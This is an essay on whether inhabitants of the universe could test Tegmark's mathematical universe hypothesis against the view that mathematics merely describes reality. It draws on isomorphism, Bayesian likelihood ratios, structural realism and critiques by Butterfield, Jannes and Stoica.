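# Can we test from inside the universe whether it is a mathematical structure?

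## Two hypotheses about mathematics and reality, and what would count as a test

The mathematical universe hypothesis is the idea that the physical universe is a mathematical object, in the same sense that a cube or the sequence of whole numbers is one. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the hypothesis and is its best-known defender. The usual view in physics textbooks is the weaker one that mathematics describes the universe, which is itself something else. Could anyone inside the universe find out which view is right?

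Physicists know how to test what the laws of nature are. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars close to the eclipsed Sun to measure how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted twice as much bending as a Newtonian calculation did, and the photographs favoured Einstein's figure. But two people who disagree about whether the universe is mathematics may accept the same equations. They would then predict the same result for every measurement, so it is hard to see what observation could settle their disagreement.

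Philosophers call the claim that physical reality is mathematics "Pythagoreanism", after the Greek thinker of the sixth century BC who supposedly believed that the world was made of numbers. Butterfield (2014), in *Our Mathematical Universe?*, a Cambridge philosopher's review of Tegmark's book of that name, notes that modern scholars no longer credit Pythagoras with this belief. Galileo wrote in *The Assayer* (1623) that the universe is a grand book written in the language of mathematics, with triangles and circles as its characters. In 1960 the physicist Eugene Wigner called the effectiveness of mathematics in natural science "unreasonable", and some people now count that effectiveness as evidence for the claim. In 1998 Tegmark proposed, in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Tegmark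 (2007) set out the hypothesis in its present form in *The Mathematical Universe*.

### Structures and their labels

A mathematical structure is a set of elements with relations between them, where the elements have no properties except those the relations give them. Tegmark illustrates this with a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members, subject to a few conditions. His example is the group with two elements, and here it is in full, in two notations.

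| With numbers | With letters |
|---|---|
| 0 + 0 = 0 | e × e = e |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | e × a = a |
| 1 + 0 = 1 | a × e = a |
| 1 + 1 = 0 | a × a = e |

Replacing 0 with e, 1 with a and + with × turns each line of the left column into the corresponding line of the right one. This matching is an isomorphism, which pairs the elements of two structures one to one and preserves every relation. Here, a pairing f is an isomorphism if f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y) for every x and y. Pairing 0 with a and 1 with e fails, because the first line becomes a × a = a, which contradicts the last line on the right. Tegmark also gives the same group in words, where even and odd make odd, and odd and odd make even. The three versions specify one structure, much as "4", "IV" and "cuatro" name one number.

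Two structures can have the same number of elements without being isomorphic. On a clock with four hours, 1 + 1 = 2, which is not the neutral element, the one that changes nothing. In the Klein four-group, which also has four elements, any element combined with itself gives the neutral element. Renaming the elements cannot remove this difference, so the two groups are different structures.

Tegmark (2026) puts the point more formally in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*. He calls a particular choice of sets and functions, labels included, a "presentation", and defines a structure as the class of all presentations that differ only in their labels. (Logicians often use "structure" for what he calls a presentation.) The 19,683 ways to fill in the table of a binary operation on three labelled elements give only 3,330 structures, because many of them differ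 only in their labels.

Nobody has ever observed the labels used in physics, such as the coordinates of a point in space or the x-axis. Tegmark writes, "There is not a shred of evidence that notation matters in physics." This is a reason to compare the universe with a mathematical structure instead of with any one way of writing that structure down.

The structures that physicists use are much larger than these. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, describes a four-dimensional curved spacetime with fields on it that obey certain equations. Tegmark thinks this would be a good candidate for the structure of our universe if it weren't for quantum physics. If there is a right structure, physicists don't yet know what it is.

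### Seeing the universe from inside and from outside

Tegmark reconciles a world that plainly changes with a mathematical structure that does not by distinguishing two views. The inside view, which he calls the frog's view, is the world as an observer within it sees it. The outside view, or bird's view, is the whole structure as a mathematician would study it.

We can draw a world of particles that move under Newton's law of gravity with time running up the page and space running across, leaving out one dimension of space to make room. A particle at rest becomes a vertical line, and a particle with constant velocity becomes a slanting one. The Moon circles the Earth as time passes, so it becomes a helix around the Earth's line. *Shut up and calculate* (Tegmark 2007), a short popular version of the argument, compares the lines to spaghetti, with an uncooked strand for constant velocity and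 two intertwined strands for the Earth and Moon. The drawing doesn't move, because it corresponds to an entire film, while the view from inside the world at any moment corresponds to a single frame.

The observer is also in the drawing, as a thick bundle of strands whose tangles correspond to particles storing and processing information. She is an embedded observer, a physical part of the system she observes, so all her measurements belong to the inside view, but the hypothesis she wants to test is about the outside view. Before she can check any theory of the whole, someone has to work out from the structure what an observer inside it would see. Tegmark ranks this problem among the most important in theoretical physics and does not claim to have solved it.

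### Claims that are easy to run together

The identity claim is that the physical universe is a mathematical structure. Tegmark derives it from the assumption that there is a reality completely independent of humans. The description claim is that the universe follows mathematical rules, perhaps perfectly, but is not itself a mathematical object.

Butterfield traces the disagreement to two meanings of the word "is". In "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens", it expresses identity, since both names refer to the same man. In "Max is tall", it expresses instantiation: Max is an instance of tallness, but he also has a weight, a temperature and countless other properties that "tall" leaves out. Butterfield accepts that the universe instantiates a mathematical structure. He denies that it is one, because a pure structure has no mass, charge or other physical quantity, and something with such quantities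 cannot be identical to something without them.

The words "perhaps perfectly" in the description claim allow a modest version and a strong one, and the difference matters for testing. In the modest version, mathematics fits some aspects of the world approximately and misses others. A phenomenon that no mathematics could capture would support this version and refute the identity claim. In the strong version the fit is complete, which makes it harder to distinguish from the identity claim. Tegmark did not clearly separate the two in 1998. He asked whether the physical world is isomorphic to some mathematical structure, and someone who believes in perfect description can answer yes. He did not insist on "is" as opposed to "is described by" until the 2007 paper.

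Philosophers would say that the identity claim makes the universe abstract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects*, the closest thing to a standard definition is that an abstract entity is outside space (or outside space and time) and has no causes or effects, though this definition raises difficulties. Numbers and sets are the usual examples. Concrete things exist at particular places and times and affect one another. PhilPapers' *abstract objects* lists "tables, tadpoles, and quasars" as examples. Under the identity claim, tadpoles still have places and dates, but only relative to other parts of the structure, and the structure as a whole has neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the distinction between abstract and concrete played no significant role in philosophy before the twentieth century, which is another reason not to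 attribute the identity claim to the Pythagoreans.

The ensemble claim goes further and says that every mathematical structure exists physically, or, in a cautious version, every computable structure, meaning one whose relations a halting program can work out. Tegmark calls this collection the Level IV multiverse and thinks the identity claim leads directly to it. But someone could hold that our universe is a structure and that most other structures don't physically exist, or that every structure has a universe built to its pattern out of some further stuff. In 1998 Tegmark asked whether the ensemble claim could make any practical difference or was "merely a useless metaphysical digression". He answered that it could, because if all structures exist, observers should expect to find themselves in a fairly typical one. Whatever that test is worth, it bears on how many structures exist, not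 on whether our universe has something beyond its structure.

Popular discussions often confuse these hypotheses with the simulation hypothesis, on which our universe is a computation run in some other world. The simulation hypothesis requires a computer, and the computer's faults, its limits or an interfering owner might leave traces for the inhabitants to find. Tegmark explicitly contrasts the identity claim with the simulation hypothesis. A structure needs nobody to run it, so the identity claim requires no computer whose faults could leave such traces.

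### What a test is

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls. It is either urn A, with 80 red and 20 blue, or urn B, with 40 red and 60 blue, and you think the two equally likely. You draw a ball and it is red. Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, uses the term "likelihood" for the probability of the evidence on a given hypothesis; here the likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

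likelihood ratio = P(evidence | A) ÷ P(evidence | B) = 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2

You update by multiplying your starting odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1, so your confidence in urn A rises from 50% to about 67%. If you put the ball back after each draw and the next two are also red, the odds reach 8 to 1, or about 89%.

A different alternative is urn C, which also holds 80 red balls and 20 blue, and differs from urn A only in having lead inside its wall where A has iron. On either hypothesis, the likelihood of drawing a red ball is 0.8 and that of drawing a blue ball is 0.2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for every draw, and the odds don't change even after a thousand draws. If you began 90% sure that you had urn A, you will end 90% sure. A magnet, however, would quickly show which urn you had.

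An observation tests one hypothesis against another if at least one of its possible results has a likelihood ratio other than 1. The choice of rival matters, because the same red ball is good evidence for A over B but no evidence for A over C. Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence*, an online text, includes a related warning that evidence can favour one hypothesis over a rival while lowering your confidence in both, as long as confidence in the rival falls more. So when a physicist calls the identity claim testable, readers need to know which rival she has in mind. A success for mathematical physics may well count against the modest description claim without affecting the strong one.

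### Three ways to be untestable

Some hypotheses are untestable in practice. An observation with the right kind of likelihood ratio is possible in principle, but nobody has the instrument, money or time to make it. These barriers can fall quickly. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, and by the early 1860s astronomers were working it out from the spectrum of starlight.

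A hypothesis is untestable in principle, relative to a rival, if every observation that anyone inside the universe could make has a ratio of 1, whatever instruments they build, even though one hypothesis is true and the other false. A hypothesis about something unobservable can still be testable. No one can look inside a black hole and report back, but physicists have views about the interior because general relativity describes it and has passed tests elsewhere. Tegmark defends parallel universes in the same way.

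Newton's absolute space is a clearer case. Newton believed there was a fact about whether the solar system as a whole was at rest or drifting at a steady speed. He also showed that, under his own laws, its bodies would move relative to one another in exactly the same way in either case. So on his view, the question had an answer that no experiment on those motions could reveal.

Most physicists today would say instead that there is no fact to test in that example, because steady motion is always relative to something and there is no absolute space. On this view, "is the solar system really at rest?" is not a meaningful question. Tegmark reached a similar conclusion in a 1998 footnote. The physicist Frank Tipler had proposed that a simulated world exists physically only if it contains an observer, whereas on the ensemble claim lifeless structures exist too. Tegmark had defined physical existence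 by what the observers in a structure perceive, so he judged the disagreement to be only about words.

The absence of evidence looks the same in these last two cases, so telling them apart takes an argument rather than another experiment, as it did with absolute space. For the universe and its mathematics, the arguments conflict. Butterfield thinks that being a structure really differs from instantiating one, and that reasoning alone shows the identity claim to be false, whatever anyone observes. Tegmark maintains that there is no meaningful sense in which two isomorphic structures are distinct. Anyone who extends that principle to the universe itself will conclude that if a mathematical structure describes the universe perfectly, there is nothing beyond that structure for the description claim to be about.

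## Tegmark's argument that the universe is a mathematical structure

Tegmark derives the claim that the universe is a mathematical structure from an assumption he calls the External Reality Hypothesis. Most physicists believe something like it. The numbered steps below summarize the derivation, which takes several pages in his 2007 paper.

1. An external physical reality exists, completely independent of humans.
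2. A complete description of that reality must be free of human concepts, which Tegmark calls "baggage".
3. A description free of baggage specifies a mathematical structure.
4. Whatever is isomorphic to a mathematical structure is that structure.

Therefore physical reality is a mathematical structure.

Tegmark had been more cautious two years earlier. *On Math, Matter and Mind* (Hut, Alford and Tegmark, 2005) is a debate among three physicists, each defending his own view of how mathematics, matter and mind are related. Tegmark wrote only that if the world exists independently of us, "it is not obvious that it can avoid being a mathematical structure". In *The utterly prosaic connection between physics and mathematics*, Visser (2017) thinks most physicists would accept the starting point, but he calls the gap between it and the conclusion "a very large one". Critics disagree about which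 step contains the gap.

### From an external reality to a complete description

Few people reject the first premise. Tegmark mentions solipsists and those followers of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics who hold that there is no reality without observation.

The second premise is less secure. Tegmark argues that a complete description would have to make sense to aliens or supercomputers that lack our concepts, but this doesn't show that such a description exists. The universe's independence from us doesn't show it either, just as a coastline's independence from surveyors doesn't guarantee that a complete map of it exists.

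A world could be entirely independent of humans and still have no complete written description. Any written description is a finite string of symbols. One could number all such strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, but nobody can number all the real numbers this way, so most of them have no finite description. If the strength of some force were one of those numbers, no finite text would describe the world completely. Tegmark accepts the mathematics and notes that a typical real number takes infinitely many bits to specify. A defender of the argument can reply that reality only needs a definite pattern of relations, whether or not anyone can write it down. This reply accommodates numbers with no finite description, but it assumes something about what reality consists of that doesn't follow from reality's independence from humans.

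Alford uses the history of physics to argue against the idea of final laws. Quantum mechanics and relativity overturned the accepted notions of space, time and determinism within a century, and he sees no reason to think such upheavals are over. Experiments also become more expensive as theories improve, so the final theory may survive only because nobody can afford to refute it. Tegmark answers that if physicists fail to find the fundamental laws, the reason will be the limits of human minds. He regards the existence of some such laws as "almost tautological". His reply is a fair answer to the historical argument, since a description could exist without anyone finding it. However, the existence of laws is nearly a tautology only if "laws" means however nature happens to work, and Tegmark's derivation requires laws that some description could state in full.

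Hut denies that the source of reality must be describable at all. Classical physicists assumed that they could specify everything about a particle, including its exact position and velocity at the same moment, but quantum mechanics showed that this was impossible. Hut expects future physics to discard other things that now seem essential to science, perhaps including our notion of a description. Tegmark's main objection to both his co-authors' views, which he calls "an admittedly emotional one", is that they are defeatist. Hut's example gives his position only weak support, because physicists replaced the classical description with another mathematical one, the quantum state, which many of them think is complete. Still, the External Reality Hypothesis does not rule out his position.

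Butterfield does not rely on these doubts. He accepts that external reality exists and that it must have a description free of anything subjective, but he still thinks the derivation fails.

### What a description without baggage leaves out

Tegmark divides a physical theory into equations and "baggage", the words that connect the equations with what we observe. His extreme example is the Norse myth in which the trunk of a gigantic tree, Yggdrasil, supports the Earth. This theory is all baggage because it defines neither "tree" nor "Earth". One could reduce the baggage by describing a tree as an arrangement of atoms, and the atoms as a state of a quantum field. Tegmark expects a final theory to have no undefined words.

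As an example, Tegmark strips the words in "God created Adam and Eve" of all meaning. This leaves a set of three elements, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and a relation R that holds only from s₁ to s₂ and from s₁ to s₃. The result is a mathematical structure, as is anything else that one can specify purely by listing entities and relations, so the third premise is close to true by definition. Tegmark acknowledges that his derivation needs "a sufficiently broad definition of mathematics".

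But the same three elements and relation also fit a company that owns two subsidiaries, or a woman with two daughters. Someone who received only the structure could not tell which it described. Tegmark concedes that stripping removes the connotations of "God", and says that anyone who wants to keep them must add entities and relations that encode them. This works rather well for the company, since no family would fit a structure that also included the shareholders, the contracts, the courts and all the atoms in them. The dispute is over whether adding relations could ever recover everything that stripping removes.

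Butterfield thinks it could not, because relations alone never specify the physical quantities. Newton's second law, F = ma, has the same form as Ohm's law, V = IR, so physicists have to add that the first is about force, mass and acceleration and the second about voltage, current and resistance. Butterfield calls a structure "applied" if it assigns values of such quantities to objects, and he accepts that nature is a structure in that sense. He says that concluding that nature is a pure structure relies on an ambiguity in the word "structure". He compares it to arguing that because Elizabeth is going to the ball, and cricketers need the ball, Elizabeth is going to what cricketers need.

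Tegmark answers that one could in principle work out the meanings from the structure. He compares the task to working from a complete list of the positions of the atoms in a car. Someone who studied the list carefully enough might discover how the car works and write the user's manual that the list lacks. Physicists, their instruments and their use of the word "force" would likewise be patterns within the structure of the universe.

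Jannes (2009), in *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"*, offers a counterexample from mechanics. A weight on an ideal spring is a harmonic oscillator, which means that the force pulling it back is proportional to its displacement. An anharmonic oscillator obeys some other force law. Physicists usually describe either one by its position q and momentum p, but they may switch to other coordinates, Q and P, as long as the equations of motion keep a certain standard form. For any oscillator that moves in one dimension under a fixed force law, they can choose P to be the energy. The equations of motion then become

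dP/dt = 0 and dQ/dt = 1, so that Q = t + Q₀.

The energy stays constant and Q increases at a constant rate. These equations are the same for both oscillators, and Jannes concludes that the mathematics does not capture all of the physical content.

The example proves less than this, because harmonic and anharmonic oscillators usually differ mathematically. A harmonic oscillator has the same period at every energy, whereas a pendulum, which is anharmonic, takes longer over a wide swing than a narrow one. This difference survives the change of coordinates, because an oscillator returns to its starting state after each period, so values of Q one period apart stand for the same state. Jannes could repair the example by choosing one of the special anharmonic oscillators whose period doesn't depend on energy. The two systems would then differ only in which combination of Q and P counts as position.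 But we measure position with rulers, which the model leaves out, and Tegmark could say that a description that included them would tell the two oscillators apart. The repaired example therefore shows that the structure of a small part of the world may not determine what that part is, which someone who makes the identity claim about the whole universe can accept.

Jannes also doubts that mathematics is as free of human concepts as the third premise requires. He regards this as partly an empirical question, and the evidence so far comes from animals. Chimpanzees can learn to add with written digits, and one parrot grasped something like zero, but no animal that we know of does advanced mathematics. Alford imagines aliens who accept Fermat's last theorem because they have checked millions of examples, and who see little advantage in our proof. Tegmark answers that alien mathematicians who seemed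 unrecognisable to us would only be exploring a different part of the same landscape. Tegmark's answer is stronger. Parrots don't know about atoms either, and few people would infer from this that atoms are partly a human construction. Similarly, the table of the two-element group could be the same whoever writes it, even if other creatures couldn't follow our mathematics or didn't care about it.

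### When isomorphic things are two

Tegmark's argument depends mostly on the isomorphism premise. *Refuting the Metaphysics of Wolfram and Tegmark* (Natal, 2024) quotes a passage from his book in which he applies the premise to the world. According to Tegmark, if you could pair every entity in physical reality with an entity in some mathematical structure, for example the strength of the electric field at a particular place with a particular number, then physical reality would be that very structure.

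Even within mathematics, the principle that isomorphic things are identical is optional. In standard set theory, {∅} is the set whose only member is the empty set, and {{∅}} is the set whose only member is {∅}. Each has one member, so as bare sets they are isomorphic, but they have different members and are therefore different sets. Mathematicians usually ignore such differences. A newer foundation for mathematics, called Univalent Foundations, turns this habit into a rule. Its central axiom, known as univalence, is

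(A = B) ≃ (A ≃ B),

where ≃ stands for equivalence. In words, for A and B to be identical is equivalent to their being equivalent, and it follows that isomorphic structures are identical. Chen (2024), in *Univalence and Ontic Structuralism*, argues that Univalent Foundations could serve as a logical framework for physics as well. So the principle is coherent as a principle about structures, and the open question is whether it covers physical things.

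Two chess sets suggest that having the same structure doesn't make two things identical. Their pieces and squares can be paired so that every relation that matters to the game is the same in both. They are still two sets, since you can burn one and go on playing with the other. The two-element group is a simpler example. You can leave a light switch alone or flip it, and flipping it twice is the same as leaving it alone. The same is true of turning over a coin. If the switch and the coin were both the group, the switch would be the coin. It isn't, so at least one of them is not the group. There is no reason to favour either, so it seems that both have the structure without being the structure.

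Hut made a related objection in the 2005 debate, calling the identity claim a category mistake. He argued that a particular chair is distinct from a chair in general, while triangles exist only in general. He had never come across a particular triangle that exists individually the way a chair does. Tegmark replied that the entire universe is a single mathematical structure, which includes all particular objects.

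The reply is brief but good. The two-element group captures only one of the coin's countless relations, so nobody needs to claim that the coin is that group. The coin also lies on a table and the switch is wired to a lamp, and if we include these relations, the two are no longer isomorphic. Two chess sets from the same factory also differ in location. Tegmark expects an infinite universe to contain an exact copy of you about 10^(10^29) metres away, and he counts the copy as a second person because it occupies a different place in the same structure. The universe as a whole has no location, and there is nothing outside it for it to be related to. Chen also distinguishes small systems from the whole world, noting that one model of a small system often fits several distinct systems, which is not a worry for a model of the whole world.

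The premise also doesn't merge things that are alike within a single structure. Chen describes a toy universe containing only two identical half-disks, arranged symmetrically. Each is next to the other and neither is next to itself, so there must be two of them. Even two elements with no relations count as two, because the number of elements is a feature of the structure. You can match a two-element set with itself in two ways, by leaving the elements where they are or by swapping them, but a one-element set in only one way.

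Two unrelated universes that are alike in every detail are a harder case. A critic may think that two such universes could exist, but the isomorphism premise implies that they are one. Tegmark's treatment of disconnected structures partly answers the critic. Two structures can always be combined into a larger one whose two parts have no relations to each other, and this larger structure is not isomorphic to either part alone. "Two universes" and "one universe" can therefore describe different structures. But Tegmark also says that a set of n unrelated elements decomposes into n structures with one element each, and by his premise those n structures are all the same structure. He thinks the difference could matter only for a measure, the rule that assigns weights to observers. A consistent defender has to say that unconnected duplicates count as two universes only as parts of a larger structure,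 and otherwise as one.

The appeal to the whole universe answers the examples of the coin and the switch, but it doesn't remove Butterfield's distinction between being a structure and instantiating one. Mount Everest is the only thing with the property of being the highest mountain, but it is not itself that property. Similarly, if nothing else shares the universe's structure, the universe may be the only instance of that structure rather than the structure itself.

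Let U be the universe, S its pattern of relations, and M a mathematical structure isomorphic to S. The isomorphism premise gives S = M. Tegmark's conclusion is that U = M, which follows only if U = S. But U = S means that the universe is nothing over and above its pattern of relations, and that is the identity claim in other words. Natal makes a similar complaint when he says that Tegmark defines equivalence for descriptions and then applies it to objects. (Natal's other argument, that calling "two things" identical already presupposes two things, proves too much, since it would also stop us from saying that Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens are identical.)

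Tegmark considers the possibility that a mathematical structure perfectly describes the stuff of the universe but leaves out some of its properties. He replies that this amounts to rejecting the External Reality Hypothesis, because nobody could describe those properties without baggage, and adds that they would have no observable effects. But a property could be independent of humans and still be impossible to describe in purely relational terms. His reply works only if we already grant that a complete relational description exists. In the 2005 debate, he listed as an assumption that the physical world is a mathematical structure, and used isomorphism to argue for the further claim that all mathematical structures exist in the same sense. In the 2007 paper, he uses isomorphism to support that assumption.

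Butterfield offers a reason to think that U is more than S. He imagines a world that obeys the laws of electromagnetism and contains a particle with a charge of +3 coulombs and another with −2. He then imagines that every charge has the opposite sign, so that the particles have −3 and +2. He means that the charges themselves are different, not just that people swap the words "positive" and "negative". The particles would move as before, because the laws treat the two signs symmetrically. (The weak nuclear force doesn't fully respect this symmetry, so the example holds only within electromagnetism.) Butterfield thinks that the flipped world would be a different state of affairs, and hence that negative charge has a nature beyond its relations to other quantities. Philosophers call this view quidditism. He claims only that the example makes it plausible.

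A defender will answer that the original world and the flipped one are isomorphic and therefore the same world. The two kinds of charge are opposites, but nothing in the structure makes one of them positive. Similarly, swapping the two non-neutral elements of the three-element group preserves every relation, although they are still two elements. The case resembles Newton's question about whether the solar system is drifting. Anyone who believes that the flip would change the world already believes that the world is more than structure, which anyone who applies the isomorphism premise to the world already denies. The example clarifies the disagreement but gives neither side a reason that the other must accept.

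### Structural realism and the collapse problem

Some philosophers of science reached a similar position by thinking about how theories fail. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects by assuming that light was a vibration in an elastic medium, the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether, but Fresnel's equations survive within the electromagnetic theory of light. In 1989 John Worrall argued from this case that scientists are often right about structure even when they are wrong about what has the structure. This position, structural realism, has an epistemic version, in which structure is all we can know. In 1998 James Ladyman proposed an ontic version, in which structure is all there is, or at least what is most fundamental. *A classification scheme for interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2017) quotes Ladyman's broad definition of the ontic version,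 which covers any structural realism that "inflates the ontological priority of structure and relations". Tegmark places his hypothesis in the ontic camp.

The camp is a varied one. *Categorical Generalization and Physical Structuralism* (2014) discusses a version with physical relations but no physical things that stand in them. It also reports a still more radical version, in which a physical relation is nothing but a set of ordered lists of formal objects, so that "heavier than" would just be a long list of pairs. Jannes objects that concrete relations cannot exist without things to relate. He is more sympathetic to a moderate version, in which the things are real but have no intrinsic properties beyond those that their relations give them. His objection doesn't quite reach Tegmark, whose structures have elements as well as relations. But Jannes also insists that the moderate version does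 not reduce the concrete existence of the things to the abstract existence of the relations, and there he and Tegmark part company. (Newman's objection, that a purely structural description of a world says almost nothing about it beyond how many things it contains, threatens both versions.)

All these views face the collapse problem. Every physical structure is isomorphic to some mathematical structure. If a physical thing is nothing but its place in a structure, and isomorphic structures are identical, then the physical structure is the mathematical one. Tegmark welcomes this conclusion, but most structural realists don't, because they wanted to describe the physical world and the conclusion seems to erase the difference between it and mathematics. *Laws of Nature and the Reality of the Wave Function* (2015) points out that without a sharp boundary between the two, we would have to regard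 the physical world as full of abstract things that cause nothing. It also quotes Bas van Fraassen, who argues that if structure is all there is to nature, "the contrast between structure and what is not structure has disappeared". Structural realism would then no longer differ from ordinary scientific realism.

If the world is a mathematical structure, there is also the question of which one. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) criticises ontic structural realists for tending to identify the world's structure with the mathematics of the best current theory, even though physicists often have several equivalent formulations that use different mathematics. Tegmark doesn't do this, because he thinks nobody has yet found the right structure. He sees no problem with different structures looking the same to their inhabitants, because in his view each structure defines its own theory.

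Steven French, another leading structural realist, has suggested that physical structures differ from mathematical ones in being causal. But a mathematician can represent "a causes b" by an arrow from a to b, and a diagram of arrows is also a mathematical structure. If causation is more than the pattern of arrows, then the physical world contains something besides structure. Chen mentions the option of including an observer in the physical structure, but this has the same problem, because in the formal model the observer's position is just a marked point.

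Another approach uses Chen's own framework, Univalent Foundations, in which one can ask whether two things are isomorphic only if they belong to the same type. Mathematicians can ask this about two metric spaces, for instance, but not about a metric space and a group. If physical and mathematical spacetimes belonged to different types, nobody could state that a physical spacetime was identical to a mathematical one. Chen admits that a structuralist would want some structural difference to justify separating the types, and leaves others to find one. Alternatively, one could put every possible state of the world into a single model and mark the state that actually obtains, but "obtains" may not be a structural notion. Chen's last suggestion accepts that the distinction between the mathematical and the physical collapses, but makes mathematics part of the physical world. It treats mathematical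 objects as physical where that is plausible and as nonexistent where it is not. This excludes the many unused structures that Tegmark's ensemble claim includes.

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), Ladyman and the philosopher Don Ross ask what makes the structure of the world physical and not mathematical, and they refuse to answer. They think metaphysicians should make only claims that help to unify the sciences, and that nothing more said about this question could do so. They still hold that the structure of the world exists independently of us and that physicists use mathematics to represent it. Butterfield likewise reads Ladyman as wanting to keep the distinction between having a structure and being one. Tegmark can find no answer to the question either, but he concludes that there is no difference between a physical structure and a mathematical one.

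## The argument that no observation could tell the two hypotheses apart

Tegmark's conclusion follows only if the universe is nothing more than its pattern of relations, and his critics think there is more to it. Physicists usually settle disagreements about what exists by looking for evidence, but an argument suggests that they could never find evidence that would settle this one.

1. The structure of the universe fixes all the evidence that its inhabitants could ever have.
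2. The identity claim and the strong description claim can agree completely about what that structure is.
3. If they agree about the structure, they imply the same probability for every observation.

Therefore every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, and none supports either claim over the other.

A measurement ends with a record, such as a pointer beside a mark, a number on a screen or a memory in someone's brain. Records of different results differ in how their parts are arranged, and the complete structure of the universe includes those arrangements. A magnet could distinguish an iron-walled urn from a lead-walled one. But the structure of the universe already includes every instrument and every response to it, so no one has a separate instrument to check whether anything lies behind the structure. The argument also works if some events happen by chance. If an atom has a 50% chance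 of decaying within an hour, that probability belongs to the structure, and both hypotheses predict a decay half the time.

There is one complication. Physicists don't know which structure the universe has, so someone who holds either claim has to spread her confidence over several candidates, S₁, S₂ and so on. The probability of some evidence E is then a weighted average:

P(E | identity) = P(E | S₁) × P(S₁ | identity) + P(E | S₂) × P(S₂ | identity) + …

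The formula for the description claim is the same, with "description" in place of "identity". P(E | S₁) is the same in both formulas, so the totals can differ only if the two claims give the structures different probabilities. Suppose there are just two candidates, and E has a probability of 0.9 on S₁ and 0.3 on S₂. If S₁ and S₂ are equally likely on both claims, E has a probability of 0.6 on both. If the identity claim made S₁ 80% likely, the probability of E would rise to 0.78, and the likelihood ratio would be 0.78 ÷ 0.6 = 1.3. But saying that the universe "is" a structure, rather than "is described by" one, gives no reason to expect one structure more than another.

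There are therefore two ways to escape the conclusion. One is to deny that structure fixes all the evidence, perhaps on the grounds that conscious experience reveals more than structure. The other is to add a further claim to one of the hypotheses, so that it favours some structures. Tegmark does this when he adds that every structure exists, or every computable one. An observation may then test the addition, but how much it bears on the identity claim depends on how closely the two are connected. If the identity claim implied the addition, evidence against the addition would count against both. If they merely go well together, a critic can accept the addition but reject the identity claim, saying, for example, that the universe has a computable structure without being one, and the ratio returns to 1.

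Observation may not even determine the structure. *Cosmology as Representation* gives an example from string theory, in which a theory of gravity in one kind of curved spacetime seems to have the same physical content as a theory without gravity on that spacetime's boundary, which has one fewer dimension. If our universe allowed two such descriptions, its inhabitants could not discover which gave the real structure. A believer in the description claim could accept both, but a believer in the identity claim would have to choose one or say that the universe is only what the two have in common. This makes the identity claim harder to state, but it would not change the result of any measurement.

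### Accepting a claim that predicts nothing

Tegmark treats the lack of evidence as a point in his favour. He writes that belief in properties beyond the structure would make Karl Popper turn in his grave, because such "bells and whistles" by definition "have no observable effects whatsoever". Popper held that a scientific claim must be one that observations could refute. But if the extra properties have no observable effects, neither does their absence. An observation that supports a claim must count against its denial, so if nothing could show that the extra properties exist, nothing could show that they don't, and Popper's objection applies equally to both hypotheses.

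In *And the math will set you free*, the physicist Cristi Stoica (2015) agrees that the hypothesis makes no predictions, but accepts it anyway. He asks us to imagine a complete list of the truths about the universe. The list contains no contradictions, and logicians know how to find a mathematical structure in which everything on a consistent list of this kind is true. If somebody discovers a new truth and adds it, the longer list has such a structure too. Stoica concludes that any consistent world is isomorphic to some mathematical structure, and hence that the hypothesis is "a plain truth that doesn't make predictions at all". He still finds it useful as a framework for every possible theory in physics.

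Stoica's argument shows how little it takes to be mathematical in this sense. He converts text into a number using computer character codes, which turns the King James Bible into a number that begins 0.1921100787. Any set of laboratory records could be converted into a number in the same way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often* that an enormous string of bits listing everything that will ever happen would count as a mathematical description of reality. He asks how we would know if we had found something that mathematics couldn't describe, and whether anyone could write a paper about it.

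This makes even the modest description claim hard to test, because anything physicists could record and publish would have a description of this undemanding kind. Lee Smolin, another physicist, denies that any mathematical object is isomorphic to the universe as a whole, and thinks the laws of nature may evolve. Stoica answers that nobody can prove or disprove this. He adds that whenever a law has broken down, physicists have replaced it with a more general mathematical one.

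Stoica moves too quickly from a list of truths to an isomorphic structure. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", every consistent list of sentences is true of some structure. But even the complete list of first-order truths about the whole numbers also holds in larger structures with extra "numbers" greater than all the ordinary ones. A structure can therefore satisfy every sentence on a list without being isomorphic to what the list describes. Stoica could avoid this problem by starting from the world instead of the list. He could take all the things in the world, keep their relations and ignore everything else about them, and the result would be isomorphic to the world by construction. This would work for any world made of definite things in definite relations, so we would learn nothing from it about ours in particular.

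Stoica moves from the claim that the universe is isomorphic to a mathematical structure to the claim that it is one by using Leibniz's identity of indiscernibles, which states that things with all the same properties are identical. If no experiment could distinguish the universe from a structure, he thinks we should accept that it is one. But Leibniz's principle concerns all properties, not only those that experiments can reveal. The wall of the urn would still be either iron or lead even if no one ever again had a magnet to test it. Butterfield thinks that the universe has mass and charge and that a pure structure has neither, so he could even use the principle to argue against Stoica that the two are different things.

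Stoica's own conclusion is quite limited. He says that we can safely ignore anything without effects if we confine ourselves to the physical world, and that he will call the universe mathematical in this sense. This is a reasonable decision about how to use a word, but someone who believes in the extras could adopt it as well. (Stoica has since offered a theorem against the view that structure is everything.)

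### The success of mathematics in physics

Tegmark does offer more ordinary evidence, beginning with Wigner's puzzle. Wigner noted that Newton could check his law of gravity only to within about 4%, yet it later proved accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of one per cent. He thought the usefulness of mathematics in science bordered on the mysterious and had no rational explanation. Tegmark says the identity claim explains this usefulness as "mathematics approximating mathematics". If the world is a mathematical structure, physicists are uncovering it bit by bit, and their theories succeed because simple structures can approximate parts of a more complex one.

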